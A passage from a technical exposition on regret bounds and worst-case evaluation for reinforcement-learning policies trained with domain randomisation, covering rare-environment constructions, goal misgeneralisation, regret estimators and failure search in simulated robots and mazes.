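So the guaranteed loss is about 0.05% of H, compared with 6.3% when the constant is 1. With the proven constants, the chains guarantee a slightly smaller loss than the bandit does, although they were meant to guarantee a larger one.

The lower bound is small partly because its constant, 0.015, has to cover cases with as few as 20 candidate actions. With 100 candidates, the last step of Jaksch and colleagues' proof gives about 810 points instead of 470.

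One family with these numbers has 50 states and 10 actions, which makes 25 chains with 4 candidate actions each. The good action raises the chance of a lift from 10% to about 10.06%. A policy that never looks for it loses only about 1,600 points in the episode, so the unavoidable loss in this family is between 810 and 1,600. Another family might force a larger loss, but this proof doesn't construct one. The figure of 63,000 is therefore best read as an illustration of how the bound scales.

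### Comparison with the upper bounds

Chen and colleagues call their bounds sharp. That is accurate for the dependence on H, since the upper and lower bounds both grow like $\sqrt H$ apart from a logarithm. They don't match in the other quantities. Dividing Theorem 2 by Theorem 3 gives

$$\frac{D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}}{\sqrt{DMH}}=M\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\log(MH)}.$$

For D = 40, M = 100 and a million steps, this ratio is about 2,700. The table shows the bounds for two episode lengths, with all constants set to 1.

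| | H = 10⁶ | H = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for every policy | 6.3% of H | 0.006% of H |
| Upper bound for optimistic elimination | above H | 0.23% of H |
| Upper bound for the randomised policy optimum | above H | 23% of H |

At a million steps, neither upper bound is informative. At $10^{12}$ steps, which would take a robot more than a thousand years at 25 steps per second, the optimal policy might lose anywhere from almost none to nearly a quarter of the points.

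The factor M comes from Lemma 1 and affects only the randomised policy optimum. The factor $\sqrt D$ also separates the lower bound from optimistic elimination, so it reflects uncertainty about how well *any* policy can do.

### Later work on the factor √D

Jaksch and colleagues left a similar gap between their upper bound of about $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for UCRL2 and their lower bound of $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ for any learner. They conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of S and D.

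In 2009, Bartlett and Tewari published a lower bound that grows in proportion to a quantity related to the diameter, rather than to the square root of D. Such a bound would have suggested that the D in Theorem 2 is necessary. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Osband and Van Roy rederived a bound similar to Jaksch and colleagues' and found that the proof of Bartlett and Tewari's bound doesn't hold without further work. They suggest treating that bound as a conjecture.

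More recent upper bounds favour the square root. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) report that an algorithm by Boone and Zhang loses on the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}\log T$, plus a term that grows like $S^{5/2}T^{9/20}$. This second term grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, but with 50 states and a constant of 1, it alone exceeds $T$ until about 50 million steps. Bourel and colleagues say that this term makes the bound less interesting.

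This result extends to domain randomisation when M is comparable to SA. A policy with memory can run Boone and Zhang's algorithm, so it can replace optimistic elimination in Lemma 1. In long enough episodes, its regret then matches the lower bound of Theorem 3 up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound for the randomised policy optimum also loses the factor $\sqrt D$ but keeps the factor M.

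For a family of 100 environments with thousands of states, SA is much larger than M, and this substitution can give a worse bound than Theorem 2. Knowing the family should help in that case, but none of these results shows whether a policy can achieve $\sqrt{DMH}$ for every such family.

### The factor M

*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent trains on a set of tasks and then faces one of them without being told which. According to the paper, Chen and colleagues' results carry over to this setting almost verbatim. The paper adds a lower bound for families whose members differ clearly, a case Theorem 3 doesn't cover, and identifies stronger conditions that allow a smaller loss. However, it analyses purpose-built algorithms rather than the policy that maximises the average return, so it doesn't narrow the factor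 M.

Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, prove guarantees for learners that have a simulator, but for a different kind of task. The learner sees a series of inputs, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and is then told the correct label. The simulator generates series of inputs. If the simulator is exact and the correct labels follow a rule from a known class, the learner can keep its mistakes over $T$ rounds to the order of $d\log T$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class.

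That task lacks two things that make domain randomisation hard. The learner's predictions don't affect later inputs, so it can't end up in a bad state and there is no diameter. The learner also sees the correct label whatever it predicted, whereas a bandit player sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The results therefore don't settle the factors M and $\sqrt D$.

They do show that a small simulator error can be expensive in a long run. If K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the simulator's distribution is from the real one, the guarantee for N simulated series includes a term of

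$$\frac{K\,T}{\log_2(1+N/T)}.$$

With 1,000 simulated series per round, the logarithm is about 10, and halving the term takes about a million series per round. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially the best possible for a learner that can only draw whole series from the simulator. If the learner can instead have the simulator continue the series seen so far, the loss grows only like $\sqrt{dT(1+K)}$.

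The hard families in this section can't settle the factor M either, because their environments are interchangeable. In the bandit, renumbering the arms turns one environment into another. If a policy with the highest possible average return renumbers the arms at random at the start of each episode, its average return stays the same, but its regret becomes equal in all M environments. Its worst-case regret is then the lowest mean regret that any policy can achieve. The same argument works for the doors. In such a family, a policy can therefore maximise the average return and also have the smallest possible worst-case regret. Showing that training on the average causes an additional loss requires a family in which a few environments need different behaviour from the rest.

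## How training on the average sacrifices rare environments

For their Proposition 2, Chen and colleagues construct a family of environments in which one needs different behaviour from all the others. In this family, the optimal policy under domain randomisation can lose a number of points proportional to H, even though another policy would lose almost nothing in any environment. The optimal policy has memory, training succeeds perfectly and no mistake is permanent, so the whole loss comes from the average objective.

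### 134 environments or 135

The family has one state and two actions. The safe action earns 0.5 points per step in every environment. The risky action earns 1 point per step in one rare environment and less than 0.25 in all the others. The figures below are calculated from this published construction, assuming a reward of about 0.125 for the risky action outside the rare environment, deterministic rewards, 100-step episodes and equally likely environments.

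The policy doesn't know which environment it is in, but a single trial of the risky action tells it. In a common environment, the trial costs 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 points, and the policy then goes back to the safe action. In the rare environment, the policy earns 1 point instead of 0.5 at each of the 100 steps, a gain of 50. With M environments, M − 1 of them common, the trial raises the average return if

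$$0.375\,(M-1)<50,$$

so M can be at most 134. Postponing the trial doesn't help, because it costs the same later and leaves fewer steps to profit from the discovery. With 134 environments, the policy with the highest average return therefore tries the risky action at the first step. With 135, it never tries it.

| Policy | Regret in each common environment | Regret in the rare environment | Mean regret, M = 134 | Mean regret, M = 135 |
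|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at the start | 0.375 | 0 | **0.3722** | 0.3722 |
| Safe action only | 0 | 50 | 0.3731 | **0.3704** |

Adding one environment raises the optimum's worst-case regret from 0.375 to 50, while its mean regret stays near 0.37. Allowing a worst-case regret of 50 improves the average by about 0.002 points per episode.

Almost all of this loss is avoidable. A policy that makes the trial with probability $q$ has a regret of $0.375q$ in the common environments and at least $50(1-q)$ in the rare one. The two are equal at $q=0.993$, which gives the smallest possible worst-case regret, 0.372, although always making the trial is nearly as good.

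Chen and colleagues use M = 4H + 5 in their proof, which would be 405 environments here, three times as many as these rewards require. They include the example to show that a simple family isn't necessarily safe. Two numbers per environment determine all the rewards, yet the optimum still has a loss proportional to H. They present the family as a case where the smoothness condition of their Theorem 4 fails, since no other environment resembles the rare one.

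### Lemma 1 is almost exact

The policy that makes one trial has a regret of at most C = 0.375 in every environment. With 135 environments, Lemma 1 limits the optimum's regret to MC = 135 × 0.375 = 50.6 points. The optimum's actual regret is 50 points, all in one environment.

The factor M in Lemma 1 is therefore not just a weakness of the proof. For any other episode length with the same payments, the optimum's loss is within 0.75 points of MC in the smallest family where it skips the trial. The lemma's bound is looser in larger families. With 1,000 environments, MC is 375, but the optimum still loses only 50.

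A loss proportional to H doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem's bound of about $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ is larger than the largest possible loss here. For M = 135 and H = 100, with D and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound is about 48,000 points, but an episode's loss is at most 100 points.

If M stays at 135 and the episode gets longer, the loss disappears. At 101 steps the possible gain is 50.5 points and the trials lose 50.25 points in total, so the optimal policy makes the trial. Its worst-case regret stays at 0.375 however long the episode becomes. The optimal policy keeps ignoring the rare environment only if M grows in proportion to H, and the bound in Theorem 2 then grows roughly like $H^2$.

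The example proves that Lemma 1 is tight, but it leaves open whether the factor M in Theorem 2 is necessary when episodes are long. Proving that it is necessary would require a family in which the optimum loses far more than $\sqrt{MH}$ while H is much larger than M.

### What sets the weight of a rare environment

Skipping the trial is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a company sends one robot to each of 135 sites, exactly one of which is the rare kind. The robots lose 50.25 points in total if they all make the trial, and 50 if none does. If the company cares only about the total, the average objective gives the right answer.

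Usually, though, the training probabilities don't measure how common each environment is in the world. An engineer who divides a friction range into finer steps adds near-copies of existing environments. The possible real environments haven't changed, but the rare one now has less weight, and one extra near-copy is enough for the policy with the best average to do badly there. Adding near-copies barely changes the smallest achievable worst-case regret.

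If the rare environment has probability $w$ in training, the trial is worthwhile on average when $50w>0.375(1-w)$, which means $w$ must be above 0.744%. This threshold is between one in 135 and one in 134.

The same happens with continuous ranges. Suppose the risky action pays off in only 1% of the friction range, which is enough for the optimal policy to try it. To be cautious, the engineer widens the range by half, but the action is useless in the added part. The share drops to 0.67% and the optimal policy no longer tries the action, even though the new range includes all of the old one.

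Random rewards lower the limit on M. Suppose the risky action pays either 1 or 0 points, and in a common environment it pays 1 on an eighth of tries. A policy may then need several tries to rule out the rare environment. The average loss rises to about 0.43 points, and the optimal policy stops making the trial at 118 environments instead of 135.

### Training that is only nearly optimal

The argument so far assumes that training finds exactly the policy with the highest average return. With 134 environments, making the trial raises the average return by less than 0.001 points out of 100, which is too little to detect in any practical training run. If training only guarantees an average return within 1 point of the optimum, then with 37 or more environments it can produce the policy that never makes the trial.

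*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of failure when the policy can see its whole environment. The paper distinguishes the designer's *true goal*, the reward used in training, from a *proxy goal*, a different reward that leads to similar behaviour in most training environments. A policy may learn to pursue the proxy goal because doing so nearly always earns the true reward too. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when such a policy meets an environment where the two goals conflict and competently pursues the proxy goal. For example, a mouse that always finds cheese in the top-left corner of a maze during training may later run to that corner when the cheese is somewhere else.

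The paper sorts environments, which it calls "levels", by whether training in them can correct a policy that pursues a proxy goal instead of the true goal. In a *non-distinguishing* environment, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a *C-distinguishing* environment, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable true reward by more than C. For example, suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, but not if walls make the cheese unreachable, because every policy then earns no true reward.

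Let $\alpha$ be the share of C-distinguishing environments in training and $\beta$ their share in later use, with $\beta > \alpha$. All other environments are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### The theorem about the average objective

In Theorem 1, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that an episode's return lies between 0 and 1. They prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy whose average return in training is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, but which is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. Its true reward there falls short of the best policy's by more than $\beta C$.

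The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, in each distinguishing environment, does so in a way that earns little true reward. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in distinguishing ones. Distinguishing environments make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so the policy's average loss there is at most $\alpha$. It loses more than C in a share $\beta$ of the environments in later use.

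For example, suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and C is 0.5. A policy that ignores the cheese can be within 0.01 of the best average return in training and still lose more than half the available return when every maze is distinguishing.

The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Many other policies also have nearly optimal averages, and which one training produces depends on the network and the algorithm. Better optimisation can also rule out the bad policy. A policy that sees the whole maze can go to the corner in one maze and to the cheese in another, so a policy with exactly the highest average is optimal in every environment that has a positive probability in training, however small. But in the example with 135 environments, the policy can't see which environment it is in, so even perfect optimisation sacrifices the rare one.

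### The theorem about worst-case regret

By Theorem 2 in the same paper, if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, its average return in any mixture of environments from the family is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This condition doesn't depend on the share of distinguishing environments in training.

If a policy can observe which environment it is in, it can act optimally in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every environment, and therefore on average over any mixture of environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the converse, that a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every mixture has worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. An engineer who wants a guarantee of near-optimal return under every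 mixture therefore needs a policy with low worst-case regret, whatever method produced it.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The environments in later use belong to the family from which training can choose.
- The training reward correctly describes the true goal even in rare environments.
- Training finds the environment with the highest regret. If it falls short of the highest regret by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$.
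- The policy can see which environment it is in.

Domain randomisation on a robot usually does not meet the last condition, because friction and mass are hidden. For hidden environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average return is within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best. Here $g$ is the smallest possible worst-case regret minus the smallest possible mean regret in the new mixture.

Suppose only the rare environment in the family of 135 occurs in later use. A policy built for it would have zero regret, so $g$ is 0.372 and the guarantee is still strong. With the ten doors, however, the smallest possible worst-case regret is 88.2 points out of 98. If the good door is always the third one in later use, $g$ is 88.2 and the guarantee is almost worthless.

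One very hard part of a family can weaken the guarantee for all the rest. If the family contains the ten doors and some ordinary tasks, a policy can lose up to 88.2 points on an ordinary task without raising its worst-case regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training can also stall once the policy's regret is within the bound everywhere, because a program that looks for the highest regret then selects only environments where no further improvement is possible.

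### Three maze games

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes of 13 × 13 squares for at most 128 steps. Each maze is one environment. They used a network without memory, which is enough because the policy sees the whole maze.

| Game | True goal | Likely proxy goal | Most training mazes | Distinguishing mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
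| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

These classifications are approximate, especially in the third game, where the best route depends on the layout. If all the extra keys lie on the way to the chests, collecting them doesn't make the route longer.

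The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100% for comparison. Only the true goal earned a reward. Domain randomisation drew new mazes in fixed proportions. The two regret-based methods trained on mazes where they estimated that the policy's regret was high. Prioritised level replay (PLR) collected such mazes from the same random draws, and ACCEL also made small changes to the mazes it had collected. Each method ran in two versions. One used the exact best return for each maze, calculated by a separate program, and the other used the best return that training had reached in that maze so far.

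Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained three to eight policies per setting, each for 200 million steps in the cheese games or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They tested each policy on 256 distinguishing mazes. Some mazes have no route to the reward, so the highest return to expect in this test is that of policies trained only on distinguishing mazes.

### Returns in distinguishing mazes

The paper plots the returns as curves, and the methods differ mainly in the share of distinguishing mazes at which the return falls.

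| Game | Domain randomisation | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Low return until the share reaches about 10% | All four versions do well at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Does well from about 1% | Most versions do well at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Low return until the share reaches about 10% | ACCEL with exact best returns does well at every share above zero; with estimated ones it does worse than domain randomisation |

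The policies trained with domain randomisation earned high returns in non-distinguishing mazes, and in distinguishing ones they still reached the corner or the dish, or carried unneeded keys, so they had not simply failed to learn.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures either. With the published settings, 200 million steps of domain randomisation cover about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of mazes were distinguishing, that came to about 16,000, but the policy for Cheese in the Corner still misgeneralised. The distinguishing mazes had little effect on the average return, as in the proof of Theorem 1. At a share of 1 in 100,000, domain randomisation would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes during training. ACCEL with exact best returns still did well at that share, because it could make many altered copies of the few it found.

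Longer training helped domain randomisation somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, at a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since further training should reduce $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million. The regret-based runs take about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because they also evaluate candidate mazes, but domain randomisation had 7.5 times as many steps in this comparison.

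The thresholds in the table vary with the setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the network's input normally contains six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which encourages the wrong goal. With only one copy of each, every method was fairly robust, even at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise but had little effect on the regret-based methods. In an earlier experiment with a different game, Langosco and colleagues found that a share of 2% was enough to prevent the problem.

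Choosing mazes by regret rather than return also mattered. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on the mazes with the lowest return, the policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the selected mazes for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of random ones. Dennis and colleagues had already described this weakness of minimising return.

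### Where regret-based training failed

The regret-based methods didn't achieve the full guarantee of the theorem on worst-case regret. Except for ACCEL with exact best returns, they too began to fail once distinguishing mazes became rare enough. Whatever the objective, the search has to be able to reach the environments that matter. When the random draws contained no distinguishing mazes, PLR had none to select, and the standard version of ACCEL couldn't create any because its edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. A variant with unrestricted edits created them and prevented misgeneralisation, even with none in the original mixture.

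A high average over distinguishing mazes can also hide failures in particular ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze from Cheese in the Corner, kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed, and tested policies with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Policies from the more advanced methods succeeded in more positions, but some still failed in certain positions. The main results are averages over 256 mazes, so they don't establish that worst-case regret was low.

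In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated best returns did worse than domain randomisation. A distinguishing maze in this game has only three chests, so a policy rarely earns a high return there by chance. The best return so far can therefore be far below the best possible return. A policy that wastes time on keys then appears to have little regret, because no policy has earned a much higher return there during training.

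As a result, ACCEL didn't select distinguishing mazes more often than chance. The same estimate harmed PLR less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility hurt it by giving the biased estimates more influence over the training mazes. With exact best returns, ACCEL did well in the same game at every share above zero, so the estimate of regret caused the problem.

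## Measuring regret and searching for the worst environment

ACCEL selected the wrong mazes in Keys and Chests because it underestimated the best possible return. People testing a finished policy have the same difficulty, because they can measure the policy's return by running it but seldom know the best possible return. They also have to find the environment where regret is largest, which random tests can easily miss.

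### Substitutes for the best achievable return

In a small environment, a program can calculate the best return $V_e^*$ exactly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for their mazes. The only error in the regret then comes from estimating the policy's mean return from a limited number of runs. The best return can be even easier to find in tasks that end in success or failure. If success gives a return of 1, failure gives 0 and nothing in the environment is random, the best return is 1 wherever success is possible, so the regret is the policy's failure rate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use this in *No Regrets* for a simulated robot that steers around obstacles. They only have to check that the robot can reach the goal, not find the best policy.

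In a larger environment, a tester can train a *specialist*, a policy for that environment alone, and calculate

$$\hat R_e=V_e(\pi_{\mathrm{spec}})-V_e(\pi).$$

No specialist can beat the best possible return, so apart from sampling noise this estimate is never too high. It is exact if training finds the best policy. But each environment needs its own training run, so testers can train specialists for only a few environments. Choosing those with the lowest returns can miss the ones with the highest regret. In the example of the robot on three floors, policy Y earned more on the wet floor than on ice, but all its regret was on the wet floor.

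It takes less compute to train a single second agent for all environments and use its return in place of the specialist's. Dennis and colleagues do this during training, and call the second agent the antagonist. The estimate is again too low if the antagonist falls short of the best achievable return, and it is negative if the antagonist does worse than the policy under test. In practice, they run both agents several times and subtract the policy's mean return from the antagonist's highest return, which can make the estimate too high.

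Another substitute is the highest return so far in the same environment. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, define a score called Maximum Monte Carlo:

$$\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(R_{\max}-\hat V(s_t)\big).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest return so far and $\hat V(s_t)$ is a network's prediction of the reward still to come from state $s_t$. The score is too low if no run has come near the best possible return, and too high if $R_{\max}$ was a lucky result. Prediction errors can make it too high or too low. The score also fails when rewards arrive throughout the episode. Suppose a perfect policy earns 1 point at each of 10 steps. The correct predictions are 10, 9, …, 1, so the score is 4.5, although the regret is 0. For such tasks, Jiang and colleagues use only the prediction at the first step.

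*Positive value loss* does not use a best return at all. It averages the amounts by which the policy does better than the network predicted, and counts any step where it does worse as zero. Let $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$ be the surprise at step $t$, where $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. The score is

$$\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{H}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big),$$

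where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later surprises lose weight. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased, because it depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. If a policy reliably does badly and the network predicts this correctly, the score is zero however large the regret.

### Two cases

In the first case, the best return is 10, the policy always gets 4 and the second agent always gets 6. In the second, a coin flip sets the return to 0 or 10 whatever the agent does, so every policy has an expected return of 5 and the true regret is 0. The table assumes one-step episodes, many runs and accurate predictions, and that no training run in the first case has had a return above 4.

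| Substitute | First case (true regret 6) | Coin flip (true regret 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 6 | 0 |
| Specialist | At most 6 | 0 |
| Second agent, mean return | 2 | 0 |
| Second agent, best run | 2 | 5 |
| Best return so far | 0 | 5 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 2.5 |

Using the best run makes sense if the environment has no randomness, because some policy could repeat that run exactly. No policy can reliably repeat a lucky coin flip, yet the best of only four runs averages 9.4.

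Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, derive a score that never exceeds the true regret if the environment is deterministic and the reward predictions are exact. At each point of a run, they add the reward so far to the predicted reward from there on. The score is the highest of these totals minus the prediction at the start. In a deterministic environment, an agent could achieve the highest total by repeating the same actions up to that point and then carrying on as before. The coin-flip environment is not deterministic, and the score there is 5 after every winning flip.

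Learned predictions can be too high, which can give an unsolvable environment a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any environment where the policy has never succeeded. This may be reasonable in training, but in a test it would hide solvable environments where the policy always fails.

Other corrections also leave errors. *TRACED* (2025) bounds the gap between positive value loss and true regret by a constant plus a term for errors in predicting the next state, but its correction reduces only the second term. *PACE* (2026) points out that scores based on complete runs avoid the bias from faulty predictions, but vary more and need more simulation.

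For a finished policy, a lower and an upper limit on the regret are often more useful than a single estimate. The regret is at least the gap between the policy's mean return and that of any better policy, and at most the gap between its mean return and a return that no policy could exceed. If the policy's mean return is 4, a better policy's is 6, and the rules of the task cap the return at 12, the regret lies between 2 and 8.

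### What random tests can establish

If a type of environment makes up a share $w$ of the family, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss it is $(1-w)^n$. A tester therefore needs about $3/w$ tests for a 95% chance of including the type at least once. For a share of 1 in 400, that is about 1,200 tests. If a policy fails only when three independent parameters are all in the highest tenth of their ranges, the share is 1 in 1,000 and the tester needs about 3,000 tests.

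A tester can sample the environment and still miss the failure if the policy fails there only some of the time. If the environment comes up in an average of 1 in 400 tests and the policy fails in half of its runs there, the tester needs about 2,400 tests for a 95% chance of observing a failure.

Conversely, a tester who observes no failures in $n$ tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Verifying a very reliable policy therefore requires many tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of observing a fall, they would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than they used to train it.

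After $n$ random tests, a fresh environment from the same distribution is worse than the worst one so far with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ environments is equally likely to be the worst. After 1,200 tests, that probability is at most 1 in 1,201, averaged over all the test sets that might have come up. For the tester's own test set, the chance that all $n$ tests missed the worst fraction $w$ of the family is $(1-w)^n$, which gives 95% confidence after 1,200 tests that no more than about 0.25% of the family is worse than the worst result.

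Neither statement limits how much worse those environments are. In the family of 135 environments, a test that missed the rare environment would have given a worst-case regret of 0.375 instead of 50. Both statements also assume random draws from the test distribution, so they apply to the real world only if the real environment resembles such a draw.

### The mean over the worst share

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the maximum. For a share $\alpha$, it is the mean regret over the worst $\alpha$ of the environments. If $R_{(1)}\ge R_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the regrets in $n$ random tests and $k=\alpha n$ is a whole number, the estimate is

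$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_{(i)}.$$

The mean regret over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the test environments is the overall mean when $\alpha=1$, and the worst result in the test when that fraction contains only $k=1$ environment. Suppose the regret is 50 in one environment out of 400 and 0.4 in each of the others. The mean regret is 0.5 over all the environments, 2.9 over the worst 5% and 12.8 over the worst 1%, and the maximum is 50.

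Unlike the maximum, CVaR depends on how common the bad environment is. If that environment's share falls to 1 in 800, CVaR for the worst 1% drops to 6.6. But testers can estimate CVaR more reliably than the maximum because it averages many results, such as the worst 100 in 10,000 tests. If the sample contains none of the bad environments, neither measure reflects them.

Rutherford and colleagues calculate CVaR for success rates. They draw 10,000 solvable environments at random, run the policy for 10 episodes in each, select the worst share, and run the policy again in those environments. They report only the second runs, because selection biases the first. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in every environment. Over 10 episodes each, the worst 1% of the 10,000 environments would show a success rate of about 58% through bad luck alone, while the second runs would give about 90% again.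 Rerunning removes the bias for the selected environments, but noise may have kept some worse ones from being selected, so the reported success rate still tends to be too high.

The size of the share can change the result considerably. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, report results for a simulated spacecraft landing with varying engine strength. With ordinary domain randomisation, the mean return was 243.0 over the worst half of the environments and 185.5 over the worst tenth. The standard error over ten training runs also rose, from 14.2 to 30.4. Because these are returns, not regrets, some of the drop may come from engines too weak for any policy to do well. Wen and colleagues write CVaR₀.₉ for the worst tenth, which Rutherford and colleagues would label 10%.

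### Directed search for failures

Instead of drawing every test at random, a tester can use earlier results to choose the next environment. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's initial pose or the shape of a racetrack. The final policy failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker. The search then works as follows:

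1. Draw many starting conditions at random.
2. Run the policy only in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
3. Repeat with new draws until the policy fails.

The tests covered five policies for each task. For the median policy, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search to find a failure in the driving task, and 3,100 times as many in the humanoid task. The search took about 6 minutes to find a case where the humanoid fell, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours.

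Retesting the conditions that had caused failures during training was simpler but less reliable. A policy may have learned to handle those conditions but still fail in similar ones. This method found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies.

A search that concentrates on difficult conditions exaggerates the failure rate, but the tester can correct for this with *importance weights*. If the search picks a condition ten times as often as random testing would, each failure there counts as one tenth. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the search can still pick every condition in which the policy might fail. For the humanoid, 15,000 weighted tests were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 random tests. But if the predictor completely misses a type of failure, a limited number of tests will usually underestimate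 the rate. The method therefore depends on the final policy failing in much the same ways as its earlier, weaker versions.

Searching only for the highest failure rate can also return many versions of the same problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, varied 25 simulator parameters, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Their search sorts environments by the robot model's internal response to the first image. It favours environments that cause many failures or produce a response for which it has found few failures.

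They compared this with two other methods, giving each 3,200 runs. The table shows how often π0.5, the general robot model Baik and Lee also tested, succeeded in the difficult environments each method found.

| Environments | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Default tasks | 98.4% |
| Found by random variation around the defaults | 77.4% |
| Found by maximising failures | 55.0% |
| Found by searching for varied failures | 38.0% |

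These figures come from environments selected for their difficulty, so they don't estimate the success rate over the whole family, and they don't measure regret. Zhao and colleagues ran each candidate four times and excluded those in which all four runs failed, because such environments might be impossible. But a policy that succeeds 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all four runs. The rule therefore excludes many solvable environments, including some with the highest regret.

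Directed search can also vary parameters that training did not randomise. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that withstood stronger pushes after its controller was trained with domain randomisation, but still fell under learned sequences of disturbances. Drawing constant disturbances at random would almost never produce such sequences. According to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025), few studies have searched for legged robot failures in this way.

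Any failure a search finds is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Retraining the policy also makes old results less useful. Wen and colleagues show that the ranking of environments by difficulty can change from one update to the next, so the search has to start again with the final policy.

### What a test report should contain

A reader can judge a claim about worst-case performance only if the report includes the following:

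- **The family.** The range and distribution of every parameter, and any difference between the training and test distributions.
- **The number of tests.** The number of environments, the runs in each and the number of separately trained policies. The report should also give the smallest share of the family that the tests had a 95% chance of including, which is about $3/n$ for $n$ random environments.
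- **The results.** Mean regret, CVaR for a stated share, and the worst result with its parameter settings. The last two should come from new runs in the selected environments.
- **The best return.** How the testers estimated it, whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low, and their evidence for treating any environment as impossible.
- **The search.** The method, the number of runs and every type of failure it found, separately from the random tests. An estimate of the failure rate from the search needs importance weights.
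- **The real system.** The number of real trials and their individual results, with any conditions that the simulator could not reproduce.

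## Training for the worst case instead of the average

If a policy has high regret in a rare environment, further training to maximise average return may not fix it, because even the policy with the highest average return may have high regret there. Reducing worst-case regret requires training that gives more weight to the environments where the policy does badly. Methods differ in how they measure poor performance and how they find those environments.

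### Return or regret

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train on the episodes with the lowest returns:

1. Draw a batch of environments and run an episode in each.
2. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst share, for example the worst tenth.
3. Update the policy on those episodes only, then start again with a new batch.

The method approximately maximises the mean return over the worst tenth of episodes. Because it ranks single episodes, that tenth also includes unlucky episodes in ordinary environments. It also learns from only one in every ten episodes it runs.

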